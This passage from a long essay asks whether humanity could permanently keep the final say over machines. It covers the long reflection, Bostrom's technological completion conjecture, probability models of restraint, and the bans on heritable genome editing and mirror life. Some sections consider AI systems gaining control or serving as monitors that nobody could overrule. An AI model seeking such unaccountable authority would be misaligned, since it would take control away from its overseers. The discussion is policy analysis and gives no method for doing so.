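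Stocker objects to the order of the steps. Removing the risk of nuclear war might require a global government, or one state with a monopoly on nuclear weapons, but whether to create such a power is one of the questions the long reflection should examine. So is whether to enhance human intelligence so that people can reflect better. This is a serious problem for Ord's version, in which safety comes first and the large decisions come afterwards. It is less serious for a viatopia, which people could build gradually while they reduced the risks, but they would still be making some permanent choices in partial ignorance.

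### A debate that may never end

The participants might also never agree. Stocker draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that some good ways of life exclude one another. Athens offered its citizens liberty and a share in politics, while Sparta offered discipline and service, and reasoning cannot produce a city with the full virtues of both. Stocker thinks there may be no single best future for the long reflection to find.

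If views still differ after the long reflection, Ord's fallback is to look for the best possible conciliation between them, as quoted in *Reading List Preview* (2022), a blog post about the idea. In a note, he considers dividing the galaxies among those views. MacAskill has floated an extreme version, in which each of ten billion people gets perhaps a thousand galaxies and can then trade. He is not sure this would be best, because if there is a correct moral view, many owners might miss it.

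Division works for people who care mainly about what happens in their own share. It would not satisfy someone who thinks machines should not rule anyone, anywhere, or someone who thinks a human-directed society will always threaten its neighbours. Such people want to limit what others may do, and would probably accept a division only if they expected to do worse by fighting.

Someone would have to decide when the debate was over and whose views counted. *Reading List Preview* raises the concern that, after lengthy thought, supporters of reflection might conclude that anyone who still disagreed with them had not reflected enough. They could then exclude a large part of humanity while sincerely believing that they were acting for everyone. Ord compares the long reflection to the Renaissance, in which most people alive at the time took no part.

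### Whether waiting is neutral

Humans keep the final say during a long reflection, so to someone who wants machines to lead, a 10,000-year wait would seem more like 10,000 years of the human-directed future than a postponement. The wait would settle the matter for everyone who lived and died during it. Any AI systems that turned out to be conscious would also have spent that time under human rule.

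Aguirre points out that a human-directed society can still hand over power later, which is a good reason for undecided people to wait. But waiting wouldn't be neutral, because the people making the choice would have grown up under human direction. Stocker suggests that Aristotle may have defended slavery because his society depended on it, and the philosophers of the long reflection might defend their own society in the same way. After thousands of years of human direction, many people could find any alternative unthinkable.

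A reader of Forethought's newsletter raised a different doubt, asking whether a safe and aligned superintelligence could answer these questions much better than people. MacAskill considered a similar idea in 2018 and said it would be "quite a reckless thing to do" to tell very capable AI systems to work out what is right and then do it. He would let them do moral philosophy and offer arguments while people made the judgements, or transfer the judgements to them gradually over a very long time. But completing that transfer would produce a machine-led future, and the people who designed it would have chosen that future before the debate had finished.

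Machines could also shorten the wait. Stocker mentions an estimate that all the humans who have ever lived performed about 10<sup>36</sup> mental operations, and that a computer the size of a planet could perform 10<sup>42</sup> every second. Stocker doubts that moral philosophy is a matter of computation. If it were, such a machine might finish the long reflection in days. A wait that short would greatly reduce the risk of losing the choice, but machines would have done nearly all the thinking, and no person could follow the argument in the time available. Supporters of a long reflection therefore face a trade-off, because the more of the work people do themselves, the longer they have to keep the world safe.

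### What someone would have to enforce

During a long reflection, somebody would have to stop every government and company from giving machines authority that people could not take back. They would also have to stop anyone from building a system that could seize such authority, since one reckless project could end the reflection for everybody.

A country could end a long reflection by growing too fast. MacAskill's 2025 essay *How to make the future better* describes how a state or company with a temporary technological lead might claim unowned resources in the solar system. It could gain perhaps a billion times the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun, and then outgrow all its rivals without attacking them. Whoever enforced the reflection would therefore need some control over space as well as over computers. They would also have to protect free debate, or the wait would leave people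 no wiser.

Stocker thinks these temptations would defeat any voluntary arrangement. A group that expects others to break the wait has more reason to break it first, and he concludes that everyone would know the reflection had no chance of being completed. That conclusion is too strong, because a group that expects the others to keep waiting, and to catch and punish a cheat, may do better by waiting too. But this would require inspection and penalties that work for longer than any state has existed.

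MacAskill lists conditions for a viatopia without naming who would enforce them. A world government could, with the dangers that Hanson describes. A group of powerful states could share the task and inspect one another, which would concentrate less power but would fail if one of them defected successfully. AI systems could do the monitoring without tiring or taking bribes, but if nobody could overrule them, the machines would already be in charge.

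The enforcer would only have to stop people from permanently putting machines in charge, not from learning how to build machines fit to govern. But if that knowledge spread and the equipment became cheaper, more and more groups would be able to defy the enforcer, and the reflection would end if any one of them succeeded.

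## Whether every possible technology will eventually be developed

Anyone protecting a long reflection would have to do so while technology kept improving. If Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is right, they could not permanently prevent humanity from learning how to build minds fit to run a civilisation unless research stopped altogether.

### The conjecture and its condition

The idea goes back at least to 2002, when Bostrom doubted that anyone could stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential (quoted in Nielsen, 2024, *Notes on Differential Technological Development*). In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) generalized the idea and named it the technological completion conjecture. According to the conjecture, if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", someone will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be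 obtained through some possible technology".

A capability is something people can do, such as flying, and a technology is one way of doing it, such as a balloon or a jet engine. So the conjecture could be true even if nobody ever built most of the machines that engineers could design. Bostrom counts a technology as possible if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints. The terms "important" and "basic" are vaguer, so a defender could dismiss almost any counterexample by saying that the missing capability was minor.

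EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* lists three works in which Bostrom proposed the idea: the 2009 essay, his book *Superintelligence* (2014) and a talk from July 2014. The book presents it in a chapter on strategy that also discusses the order in which technologies should arrive. The published talk, *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* (Bostrom, 2014), states the condition more briefly as "unless civilization collapses".

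The difference between the two conditions matters to anyone who hopes for permanent restraint. Suppose a world government closed every laboratory while its citizens lived in comfort for a million years. The talk's version would be false, because civilisation would not have collapsed, but the 2009 version would still hold, because research would have ceased. Bostrom describes such a world in the 2009 essay, where a very stable political system uses surveillance and population control to keep things as they are.

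He explains the conjecture by picturing all the basic capabilities that technology could provide as a large but finite box, and research effort as sand poured into it. Where you pour the sand decides which corner fills first, but if you keep pouring, the whole box fills. The sand spreads because progress in one field helps others. Better instruments might make a neglected technology so easy to develop that a tiny effort would be enough, or scientists might find an indirect route to the same capability.

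The conjecture could be false in two ways. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach with any amount of effort. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even as they continued other research. Supporters of restraint hope for the second. They would have to keep blocking work on the capability as progress in related fields brought it closer. That would be easiest for a capability that needs large, dedicated experiments and hardest for one that follows from ordinary progress in computing. Bostrom doesn't prove that such restraint must fail, and he accepts that someone might find the general idea plausible and still look for exceptions.

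A possible technology can also take centuries to be developed. The Chinese flew paper lanterns on hot air many centuries before people first rode in a hot air balloon in 1783. Craftsmen in ancient Mexico put wheels on small clay animals, but their societies apparently didn't use wheels to move heavy loads. Nobody had banned either invention. Such gaps are probably shorter now that research is far larger and better organised, but a technology that arrives 500 years late won't help or threaten anyone alive today.

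### Obtaining a capability and using it

The conjecture supports only the weakest of the four claims a universalist might make, that someone obtains the capability. Bostrom thinks that how people then use it, if at all, may depend on the order in which technologies arrive, on laws and culture, on individual choices and on chance.

The conjecture also gives no reason to expect a machine-led future. If it is true, people will eventually have every possible tool for finding secret computing centres, checking whether an AI system is honest and enforcing a treaty without war. A civilisation with all these tools might keep the final say in human hands more securely than any government could today.

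If enforcement tools were developed early, their owners could shut down research before anyone obtained the other capabilities. The conjecture applies only if research continues, so it would no longer hold. The capabilities developed first may therefore determine whether the others are ever developed.

### Choosing the order

Bostrom's policy of differential technological development applies this idea. He wants people to slow dangerous technologies, especially those that increase existential risk, and to speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against dangers from nature or other technologies. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a university outline of the book's argument, treats the principle as relevant to whether governments should slow the development of superintelligence or of ways to enhance human thinking.

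In the 2014 talk, Bostrom connects the policy to the conjecture by arguing that if we will have to face every dangerous technology at some point, we can choose only the order. He would rather face superintelligence before advanced nanotechnology, the manufacture of things from individual atoms. He thinks a superintelligence could protect us from nanotechnological weapons, but that the reverse is not true.

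The order in which nanotechnology and superintelligence arrive could matter even if both are eventually developed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each has a 10% chance of destroying humanity if we face it unaided. If nanotechnology comes first, we have to survive both dangers, and the total risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. If superintelligence comes first and removes the danger from nanotechnology, the total risk is 10%. But if hurrying to build superintelligence first doubled its own risk to 20%, the advantage would disappear.

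Bostrom uses the same example to show how easily the conclusion of this kind of reasoning can reverse. Nanotechnology could bring great benefits to medicine, which is a reason to fund it, but terrorists could also use it, which is a reason not to. If responsible people don't develop it, however, irresponsible people will, so perhaps we should fund it after all. But if the responsible people are already ahead, more money will only leave them less time to prepare for the dangers. Yet nobody prepares seriously until a large project is under way, which is a reason to start one early. Bostrom continues for several more steps and sees no clear reason to think he has reached the last one.

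Nielsen finds it hard to say which technologies count as protective. A shield against nuclear missiles seems defensive, but critics of Ronald Reagan's "Star Wars" programme feared that a country with such a shield would be more willing to strike first. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies that reduce risk, while Nielsen expects it to increase risk unless people design it very carefully. Bostrom also recommended getting superintelligence early, but Nielsen suspects that few people today would regard work on it as a safety measure. He accepts that some cases are clear, such as fire-resistant building materials. But Bostrom intended the policy for new technologies with distant effects, and those are the hardest to apply it to.

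For the choice between human and machine direction, the policy would mean learning to check and overrule powerful machines before building machines that could rule. There might be little time between the two. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers the possibility that AI systems could make a century's worth of discoveries in a decade. At that speed, a safety technology that would have arrived ten years before the danger would arrive one year before it.

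### Many actors and many years

In the talk, Bostrom notes that the "we" who decide whether to pursue a technology might be the people in the room, or Britain, or the Western democracies. Any of these groups can truthfully say that others may go ahead without it, but humanity as a whole can't, because there is nobody else. So the argument that someone will develop the technology anyway depends on how many actors decide separately and how likely each one is to act.

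If a single actor has a 1% chance each year of taking a forbidden path, it has a 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%, chance of holding back for a hundred years and about a 63% chance of taking the path within that time. With *N* independent actors, each with a yearly chance *p*, the probability that at least one takes it within *T* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*NT*</sup>.

Twenty actors who each have a 0.5% chance per year of taking the branch are individually more cautious than the first actor, but the probability that at least one of them takes it within a century is over 99.9%. If inspections and penalties cut each actor's yearly chance to 0.001%, that probability falls to about 2%. The following table extends these made-up cases and adds two in which the yearly chance declines over time.

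| Chance of taking the branch | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| One actor at 1% a year | 63% | Over 99.9% | 100% |
| Twenty actors at 0.5% a year each | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 100% |
| Twenty actors at 0.001% a year each | 2% | 18% | 100% |
| A total of 1% a year, halving every decade | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| A total of 1 in (100 + *n*) in year *n* | 50% | 91% | 100% |

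Strict enforcement of a ban only delays a technology if the enforcement never gets stricter. If twenty actors each had a 0.001% chance a year of breaking the ban, the chance that at least one would break it during the 10,000 years that MacAskill has imagined for a long reflection would be 86%.

The result is quite different if the chance fades quickly. Suppose the actors' combined yearly chance of taking the branch is 1% for the first ten years and 0.5% for the next ten, and continues to halve every decade. The probability that anyone ever takes the branch levels off near 18%, and almost all of the danger falls in the first fifty years. A universalist would then be wrong to say that someone is bound to take the branch eventually.

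But the chance has to fade fast enough. In the last row it also begins at about 1% and shrinks towards zero, yet someone is certain to take the branch eventually. Somebody will act sooner or later if the sum of the yearly chances grows without limit, but nobody may ever act if the sum stays finite and no single year makes the branch certain. Bostrom similarly says that a civilisation's pattern of repeated collapse and recovery must eventually end unless the chance of breaking out of it falls to zero quickly enough.

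A forbidden technology might become less tempting as people found safer ways to get what they wanted from it, or grew up thinking of it as disgusting. Inspectors might also improve faster than smugglers. But cheaper equipment would let more actors build the technology. Nielsen uses the company ASML to show that the number of actors can stay small for a while. ASML has a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips, and the United States has pressed it since 2018 to restrict sales to China. Nielsen thinks competitors could copy its technology but might need well over a decade.

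The formula also assumes that the actors decide independently, but governments watch one another and share many fears. Suppose there is a 50% probability that all twenty abhor the technology and will never use it, and a 50% probability that each has a 0.5% chance of using it per year. Each actor's average yearly chance is then 0.25%. If twenty actors with that chance decided independently, the probability that at least one would use the technology within a century would be 99.3%. Because these actors either all abstain or all might use it, the probability is only about 50%. However, their links could make further use more likely once one actor has used the technology, since the others might follow its example.

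A catastrophe could also end all research before anyone took the forbidden branch. As an illustration, suppose the risk of this stayed at Ord's one in six per century, although that figure is too high here because it includes catastrophes that would leave machines able to continue research. Each year, the catastrophe would be about nine times as likely as a breach by the twenty strictly supervised actors. The forbidden branch would come first in only about 10% of cases, and in the rest it would remain untaken only because a catastrophe had ended research.

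### Competition and technological determinism

These calculations are incomplete without a reason why anyone would take the branch. One such reason comes from technological determinism, the view that technology develops largely according to its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. In its strongest form, this view holds that people have no real say in how technology develops or how it changes society.

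The Polish writer Stanisław Lem came close to this view in *Summa Technologiae*, his 1960s study of future technology. Konior's *Existential Technologies* quotes his remark that civilisation "does not function as it wishes, but as it must". Lem meant that civilisation contains what people collectively wanted but also much that nobody intended. Bostrom's conjecture does not require so strong a claim. He allows that if history were rerun, the Industrial Revolution might happen at another time and place, or not at all.

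Critics reply that people's desires drive technology. EBSCO's *Technological determinism* gives the example of new drugs, which companies develop because patients want treatment. Bostrom claims that nobody can stop a commercially promising technology, but Nielsen points out that a technology's commercial potential can depend on what the public will accept. Public opposition to nuclear power made some types of reactor so expensive to develop that companies have hardly explored them.

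Determinism also has political effects, which Dotson (2015) credits the political theorist Langdon Winner with first analysing in 1977. Dotson notes that scholars widely recognise determinism's antidemocratic slant. Citizens who think a technology is unavoidable have little reason to debate it. If they stay silent, its builders meet no resistance, and the technology arrives as predicted. The employee who told Teslo that nobody could stop superintelligence may have contributed to this effect.

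The political scientist Allan Dafoe defends a more limited determinism. In a 2015 article, he argued that writers mostly use the term to dismiss other people's claims, and that either technology or social choice can have more influence, depending on the conditions. Ten years later, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, he recalled an old argument against determinism, that technology "merely opens the door". He replied that military and economic competition pushes us through it. Many groups may ignore a new technology, but if one group gains an advantage by using it, the others must eventually adopt it or lose their resources to that group. He also thinks that people who want to shape history need a realistic picture of these pressures so they can focus their effort where it will have a lasting effect.

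Bostrom describes the same pressure in a second essay, *The Future of Humanity*. When a country adopted policies that stopped growth, others continued to develop until they could invade it or force it to reform. A singleton would have no outside competitor, so it could stop growth without being overtaken. This fits the calculations above, since a singleton reduces the number of actors to one and might also lower that actor's chance of developing a technology over time.

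Dafoe's mechanism supports the stronger universalist claims better than the conjecture does, because it explains why people would use a technology and why its use would spread. But it applies only where the technology gives its users an advantage. A state that let machines direct its economy and army might outperform its neighbours, who would then feel obliged to do the same. If the machines instead made disastrous mistakes or turned on their owners, the neighbours would have good reason to hold back, provided the damage stayed within that country.

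Strong competition would also be a problem for universalism. If machine-led societies always defeated human-directed ones, human direction could survive only where no machine-led rival could reach it. Universalism therefore requires enough competition to push some society onto each path, but not so much that the societies on one path eliminate all the others.

### More histories than one civilisation can live

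Even a civilisation that obtained every capability could live through only one history. If its history depended on 37 choices, each with two options, it would live through only one of 2<sup>37</sup>, or about 137 billion, possible combinations.

Some choices are compatible. A country can build both wind farms and nuclear power stations, for example. But a civilisation that eventually builds every possible technology must still build them in some order, and fourteen technologies can arrive one after another in about 87 billion orders. The order can affect whether anyone survives, as the example of superintelligence and nanotechnology showed.

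Looking back on *Summa Technologiae*, Lem explained that he had written about what could happen, not what would. He compared the book to a climbing guide for the Alps. Someone who writes such a guide doesn't claim that every climber must reach every peak, just as "a person in a restaurant is not required to order all dishes".

A universalist could answer that people might settle the galaxy and make different choices around different stars, so that with enough settlements each option would probably be chosen somewhere. But every further two-way choice doubles the number of possible histories. *Superintelligence 27*, a post from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, puts the number of stars we can detect at about 10<sup>22</sup>. With 73 choices there would be about one history for each of those stars, and a real civilisation makes far more choices than that.

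Humanity may not spread so widely in any case. *Against the Empire* (Ćirković, 2008) contrasts an "empire-state", which colonises one star after another, with a "city-state", which stays near home and uses its resources more and more efficiently. Ćirković expects advanced civilisations to resemble the city-state. He argues that the urge to spread and leave many descendants comes from natural selection, and that minds that no longer reproduced biologically would have little reason to keep it. Long distances would also delay communication within a large civilisation. His models are deliberately simple, and the argument from many actors counts against his conclusion, because a single group that kept the urge to expand could settle the galaxy while everyone else stayed at home. But if he is right, there will be fewer separate places to try different branches.

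The argument from number refutes the claim that every possible history will happen, but not the weaker claim that both human-directed and machine-led futures will happen, which requires only one history of each kind. If one of the 37 choices were whether humans or machines direct civilisation, about 69 billion of the combinations would be human-directed and the same number machine-led. Even if both kinds of future happened, people would still have a great deal to decide, because machine-led histories could range from Tegmark's benevolent world to one in which machines let humanity die out.

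### If the universe is infinite

One version of universalism doesn't depend on our descendants. In an infinite universe, every possible history may occur somewhere. The philosopher Joshua Knobe and the physicists Ken Olum and Alexander Vilenkin explored what this would mean for ethics in a 2006 paper. Bostrom mentions a similar idea in a note to his 2009 essay, saying that if we live in what he calls a "Big World", infinitely many observers make every observation a human could make.

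A finite region of space may have only a finite number of noticeably different arrangements of matter. Nobody knows whether the universe is infinite, but if it contains infinitely many such regions and their starting conditions vary at random, any history with a probability above zero should occur in some of them, including one in which people exactly like us chose the other future. Infinite size alone would not be enough, because an infinite universe could keep repeating a few patterns, just as the even numbers go on forever without including 3.

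Unlimited time would not guarantee that every possible history would occur either. Bostrom points out that a closed system with a finite number of states must eventually settle into one state or start repeating itself, and it could do so without passing through all its possible states.

If every history does occur somewhere, some moral theories have trouble explaining why our choices matter. Suppose that what counts is the total happiness in the universe, and that this is already infinite. A good decision on Earth would add only a finite amount, which would not make the total any larger. In the 2014 talk, Bostrom acknowledged that utilitarians face this difficulty. But the same reasoning would make it pointless to feed a hungry child, so it gives no special reason to abandon the choice between human and machine direction. The difficulty is at least as good a reason to doubt that we should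 judge actions by adding up the happiness of an infinite universe.

The cosmic version also doesn't rule out a lasting decision on Earth. Humanity could keep machines from taking charge here for as long as it survived, even if people in some unreachable region had handed over control long ago. What happened there would not affect anyone here. A doctor has the same reason to treat her patient even if another doctor, unimaginably far away, is letting an identical patient die.

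## Heritable genome editing and mirror life as tests of restraint

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, thought humanity could leave some technologies undeveloped. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay in Wired (2000), he warned that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could all produce things that copy themselves, so one accident or attack might spread without limit. He doubted that people could escape the danger by moving into space, and he expected defensive shields to be at least as dangerous as the technologies they guarded against. The only realistic alternative he saw was to stop developing the most dangerous technologies and give up the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge, which he called relinquishment.

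Joy's model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons. By his account, the United States realised that such weapons would take enormous effort to create but rogue states or terrorists could then easily copy them, so it would be safer not to create them. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 extended the ban to other countries. The precedent is weaker than Joy made it sound, because the Soviet Union signed the convention and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. The transhumanist philosopher Max More replied within weeks in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) that Joy's ideas about relinquishment were unrealistic.

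Biologists have since tried to hold back heritable genome editing, which was close to being used when their efforts began, and mirror life, which nobody can create yet.

### The 2015 statement and the edited twins

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an egg, a sperm or an embryo, so the resulting child can pass the change on to later generations. Hospitals already use gene therapies, but these alter only cells that play no part in reproduction, such as blood or liver cells.

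The editing tool CRISPR made heritable changes to the genome far easier in the early 2010s. In December 2015 the national academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit in Washington. Its organising committee wrote in the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015) that it would be "irresponsible to proceed" with any clinical use of heritable editing until researchers had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed that the use was appropriate. One of its reasons was that altered genes would be hard to remove from the population and would not stay within one country.

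The committee wanted intensive laboratory research to continue, including on human embryos, provided nobody used an edited embryo to start a pregnancy, and it wanted to revisit the question regularly. Joy, by contrast, had asked people to give up knowledge. One of the committee's members, Paul Berg, had helped lead a similar effort in the 1970s, when biologists paused some experiments on combining DNA from different organisms. Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ*, an opinion column, says the pause led to safety guidelines under which the research resumed.

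In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR to try to make them resistant to HIV. A second summit met in Hong Kong that month, and the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) called his claim "deeply disturbing". It recommended an independent investigation but condemned the procedure even if the claim was true, on the grounds that He had lacked an adequate medical reason, designed the study badly, worked without transparency and failed to protect the people involved. In 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

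The same committee also decided that it was time to define a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards clinical trials. So the scientists who condemned He were already planning for how others might do something similar properly. They wanted a delay until certain conditions were met, and if clinics meet those conditions and edit embryos lawfully, that will not be a failure of restraint.

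### The law, and the companies that want to change it

About 70 countries forbid starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, according to Diena.lt's *Genetiškai redaguoti kūdikiai*, a Lithuanian news report. The United States does so indirectly, through a provision that Congress has to renew every year and that bars the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for such experiments. British law forbids clinics to implant an embryo with altered DNA, except to replace faulty mitochondria. The European Union bans gene therapy trials that would change a participant's heritable DNA. China had no specific offence when it tried He Jiankui, so the court convicted him of practising medicine illegally. In 2021 China made implanting an edited embryo a crime, with a maximum sentence of seven years.

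Several companies now hope to offer what these laws forbid. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* names three start-ups that were considering it in 2025: Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out, and one of them, Cathy Tie, started another company, Origin Genomics. Its work was at an early stage when a reporter toured its New York laboratory for NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026). Origin's scientists test editing tools on stem cells taken from embryos donated by couples with inherited diseases. Tie says she will proceed slowly, with independent oversight, and hopes to gather enough evidence to persuade Congress to lift its ban.

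Embryo editing is attractive partly because of its potentially low cost. Gene therapies for patients already born often cost millions of dollars each. Undark reported that Lucas Harrington, who later co-founded Preventive, estimated in 2024 that editing an embryo could cost as little as a few thousand dollars.

In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy and two other bodies called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable genome editing. In October 2026, according to *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026), the bioethicist Lainie Friedman Ross and her co-author Emily Packard Dawson argued in the medical journal *JAMA* for standards backed by credible international oversight. The law professor R. Alta Charo, who sat on the 2018 committee, told NPR that she fears "genome-editing tourism", in which clinics open wherever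 the rules are loosest.

Meanwhile, the research that the 2015 committee encouraged has been weakening the safety argument for waiting. CRISPR cuts both strands of the DNA, and in embryos this can destroy a whole chromosome. A newer method, base editing, changes single letters without such a cut. *A New Gene Editing Technique May Reduce Some CRISPR Risks* (Hurt, 2026) reports that the geneticist Dieter Egli and his colleagues at Columbia University used it on early embryos without detecting any chromosomal damage. They posted the result in June 2026, before peer review, and wrote that clinical use "remains premature". But Amander Clark, a professor in Los Angeles who was not involved in the work, told reporters that she had seen no future for editing human embryos six years earlier but now thought it might one day be possible to treat them.

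If safety were the only objection, successful experiments would eventually end the restraint. But the committee also required broad agreement in society, which depends on what people want, not on experimental results.

### Whether He took the branch

He's experiment shows that someone has used heritable editing, which is one of the four claims a universalist might make. Whether anyone has the full capability depends on how we describe it. People can produce a child from an edited embryo, but nobody has shown that they can do what the companies promise, which is to reliably correct a disease gene in an embryo that then becomes a healthy child.

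The third claim, that a society built on the technology survives, is still far from true. The authorities stopped He. His work could have a permanent effect, because the twins may pass on their altered genes. But a society that routinely edited its children would need clinics, trained staff and a steady supply of willing parents. A few people with altered genes would not make such a society, even if their descendants carried those genes for many generations.

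Editing is even further from being dominant. It requires in vitro fertilisation (IVF), which accounted for 2.6% of American births in 2023. Even if clinics had edited every embryo behind those births, only about one baby in 38 would have been affected.

He Jiankui showed that the ban on heritable genome editing could be broken, but not that every path will be taken. The ban can still prevent most of the harm despite an occasional breach, because each breach mainly harms the children concerned and their descendants. A ban on something that could spread across the world by itself, as mirror life might, can't tolerate occasional breaches in the same way.

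### A field that abandoned its own goal

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed components and its proteins from left-handed ones. Mirror life would consist of organisms, probably bacteria at first, whose molecules had the opposite handedness. Ordinary evolution could not produce them, because it works in small steps and the reversal would have to happen all at once.

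In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror organisms. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) explains that immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might not respond to a mirror bacterium. The viruses and predators that control ordinary bacteria might also be unable to attack it. The scientists could not rule out that a mirror bacterium would spread through many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Medicines and resistant crops could protect only a small part of what was at risk.

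Nobody has observed a mirror bacterium, so all of this is inference. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* points out that such an organism would begin at a disadvantage because it could use fewer nutrients. British government advisers have noted that its reversed molecules might help it evade immune systems but might also make it worse at infecting ordinary cells, according to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language report. The 38 scientists called their analysis "necessarily uncertain", but thought the possible harm was so large that anyone who wanted to create mirror life should first have to produce compelling evidence that it was safe.

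The warning was unusual because some of its signatories had wanted to build mirror bacteria. The first author, Kate Adamala, had been one of four lead researchers on a large mirror-cell project funded by the US National Science Foundation, according to Mint. The group also included the Nobel laureates Jack Szostak and Gregory Winter, along with specialists in immunology, ecology and biosecurity. Most of them were sceptical about the danger at first but changed their minds while working through the evidence, which the group set out in a separate 299-page report.

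They also had little to lose by stopping. Mirror molecules may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can make them without mirror bacteria. The signatories therefore asked for a ban on research aimed at creating mirror organisms and controls on a few of the steps toward them, but no new restrictions on most work with mirror molecules.

They thought that keeping the bacteria in a secure laboratory would not have been enough, because accidents happen even there and, once one team had succeeded, others could copy its methods without the safeguards. Joy had described the American decision on biological weapons in almost the same terms. It is best to stop before anyone succeeds if the first success is difficult and copying it is easy.

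### From a warning to rules

The signatories judged in 2024 that the capability was "likely at least a decade away" and would need large investments. Szostak thought it was probably quite some way off. *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives a range of 10 to 50 years, depending on how many of the steps prove difficult, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein and colleagues, 2026) gives 10 to 30 years. Cara (2026) reports in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* that many scientists, including some who are pressing for a ban, believe the knowledge will arrive eventually.

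Since the warning, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund has held meetings in Manchester and at the Pasteur Institute in Paris, and scientists and regulators met again in Singapore in September 2026. Kz24.news reports that the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisory board warned in 2026 of potentially catastrophic consequences. In July 2026 the research institute RAND published *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, which aims to stop "anyone, anywhere" from creating it. The Straits Times article calls for global rules and for checks on orders of synthetic DNA and RNA.

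Almost all of this is advice, so restraint still depends mainly on researchers who have chosen not to try and funders who prefer not to pay. John Glass, a synthetic biologist who signed the warning, says "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a very bad idea. Yet Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that preventing it is proving harder than one might think.

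Mint correctly says that the moratorium on mirror life has held so far. The researchers who dropped their own plans made a real sacrifice. But nobody has yet been able to create mirror life and chosen not to. The harder test will come when several laboratories could succeed within a year or two if they tried.

### Why one restraint has been easier than the other

The mirror-life researchers had advantages that the opponents of embryo editing lacked.

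| | Heritable genome editing | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|
| Who could do it now | Probably many laboratories working with fertility clinics | Nobody |
| Profit given up | Possibly large | Small, as far as anyone can tell |
| How visible a violation would be | Easy to hide after the birth | Long preparations might show, but an escape might go unnoticed until too late |
| When restraint began | When the tool was already in wide use | At least a decade before the capability |

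A ban is harder to keep when many people could break it, and many could edit an embryo. He Jiankui needed an editing tool that laboratories everywhere already used, a team with some skill in IVF, and couples who would take part. For mirror life, Mint observes that the community was small enough to coordinate and that its pioneers could be persuaded to abandon their work. This advantage will shrink if the tools become cheaper and more widespread, because a ban that began with a few dozen people who knew one another may then have to bind thousands of strangers.

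The profit from editing embryos is harder to estimate than its promoters suggest. Tie speaks of hundreds of millions of people with inherited diseases, but many couples could avoid passing on a disease by testing their IVF embryos and choosing a healthy one. Nicole Ezra, who donated embryos to Origin with her husband, has a condition that causes bowel cancer, and each of her embryos has about a one in two chance of inheriting it. If a couple like the Ezras has three embryos, the chance that all are affected is about one in eight. Editing would help couples whose embryos are all affected, and those who, like the Ezras, found a healthy embryo but lost the pregnancy.

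The market would be far larger if parents could also buy greater intelligence or height. Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing researcher at Berkeley, told NPR that he thinks this is the companies' real aim. Tie denies that it is Origin's. Undark describes a June 2025 meeting in Berkeley where about 100 people discussed both preventing disease and engineering smarter and stronger children. Mirror bacteria have no comparable group of customers. According to Mint, no commercial money had gone into the dangerous part of the work, and no state had tied its competitive position to being first. Both could change, and RAND urges governments to act before scientific progress or geopolitical incentives make prevention impossible.

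Joy expected a ban to be hard to verify when forbidden work looks like permitted work. Embryo editing fits this description closely, because in many countries a scientist may legally edit an embryo, and the offence begins only when a doctor places it in a womb. The child would look like any other, and inspectors would have little chance of detecting the change without comparing its DNA with its parents'. The world learned about He's experiment because he announced it. A clinic would have to advertise, at least discreetly, to attract paying customers, but a wealthy couple could use a private doctor without any advertising.

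The gap between permitted and forbidden work is wider for mirror life than for embryo editing, because making a few mirror molecules for a drug is a long way from making a whole organism. The controls that the 38 scientists proposed would widen this gap further by stopping anyone well before the last step. The difficulty and expense of that step would also help. Timing matters more than it does for embryo editing, because inspectors who found a mirror bacterium after it escaped would be too late.

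Starting early also means fewer people have a stake in continuing. Joy describes how the physicists who began building the atomic bomb for fear of a German one carried on after Germany's defeat, and he suspects they did so because the first test was so near. Origin already has a laboratory, investors, including the Ezras, and families who hope for healthy children. Adamala and her colleagues asked people to abandon an ambition, which is easier than asking them to close a business or give up hope of a treatment.

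These differences could all change. If someone discovered a profitable use for mirror bacteria, or a government began to want them, their situation could come to resemble that of embryo editing, except that a single violation would do far more harm. Permanently handing civilisation over to machines would be like mirror life in the harm a single violation would do, and like embryo editing in that there is money to be made along the way.

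### What would count against "eventually"

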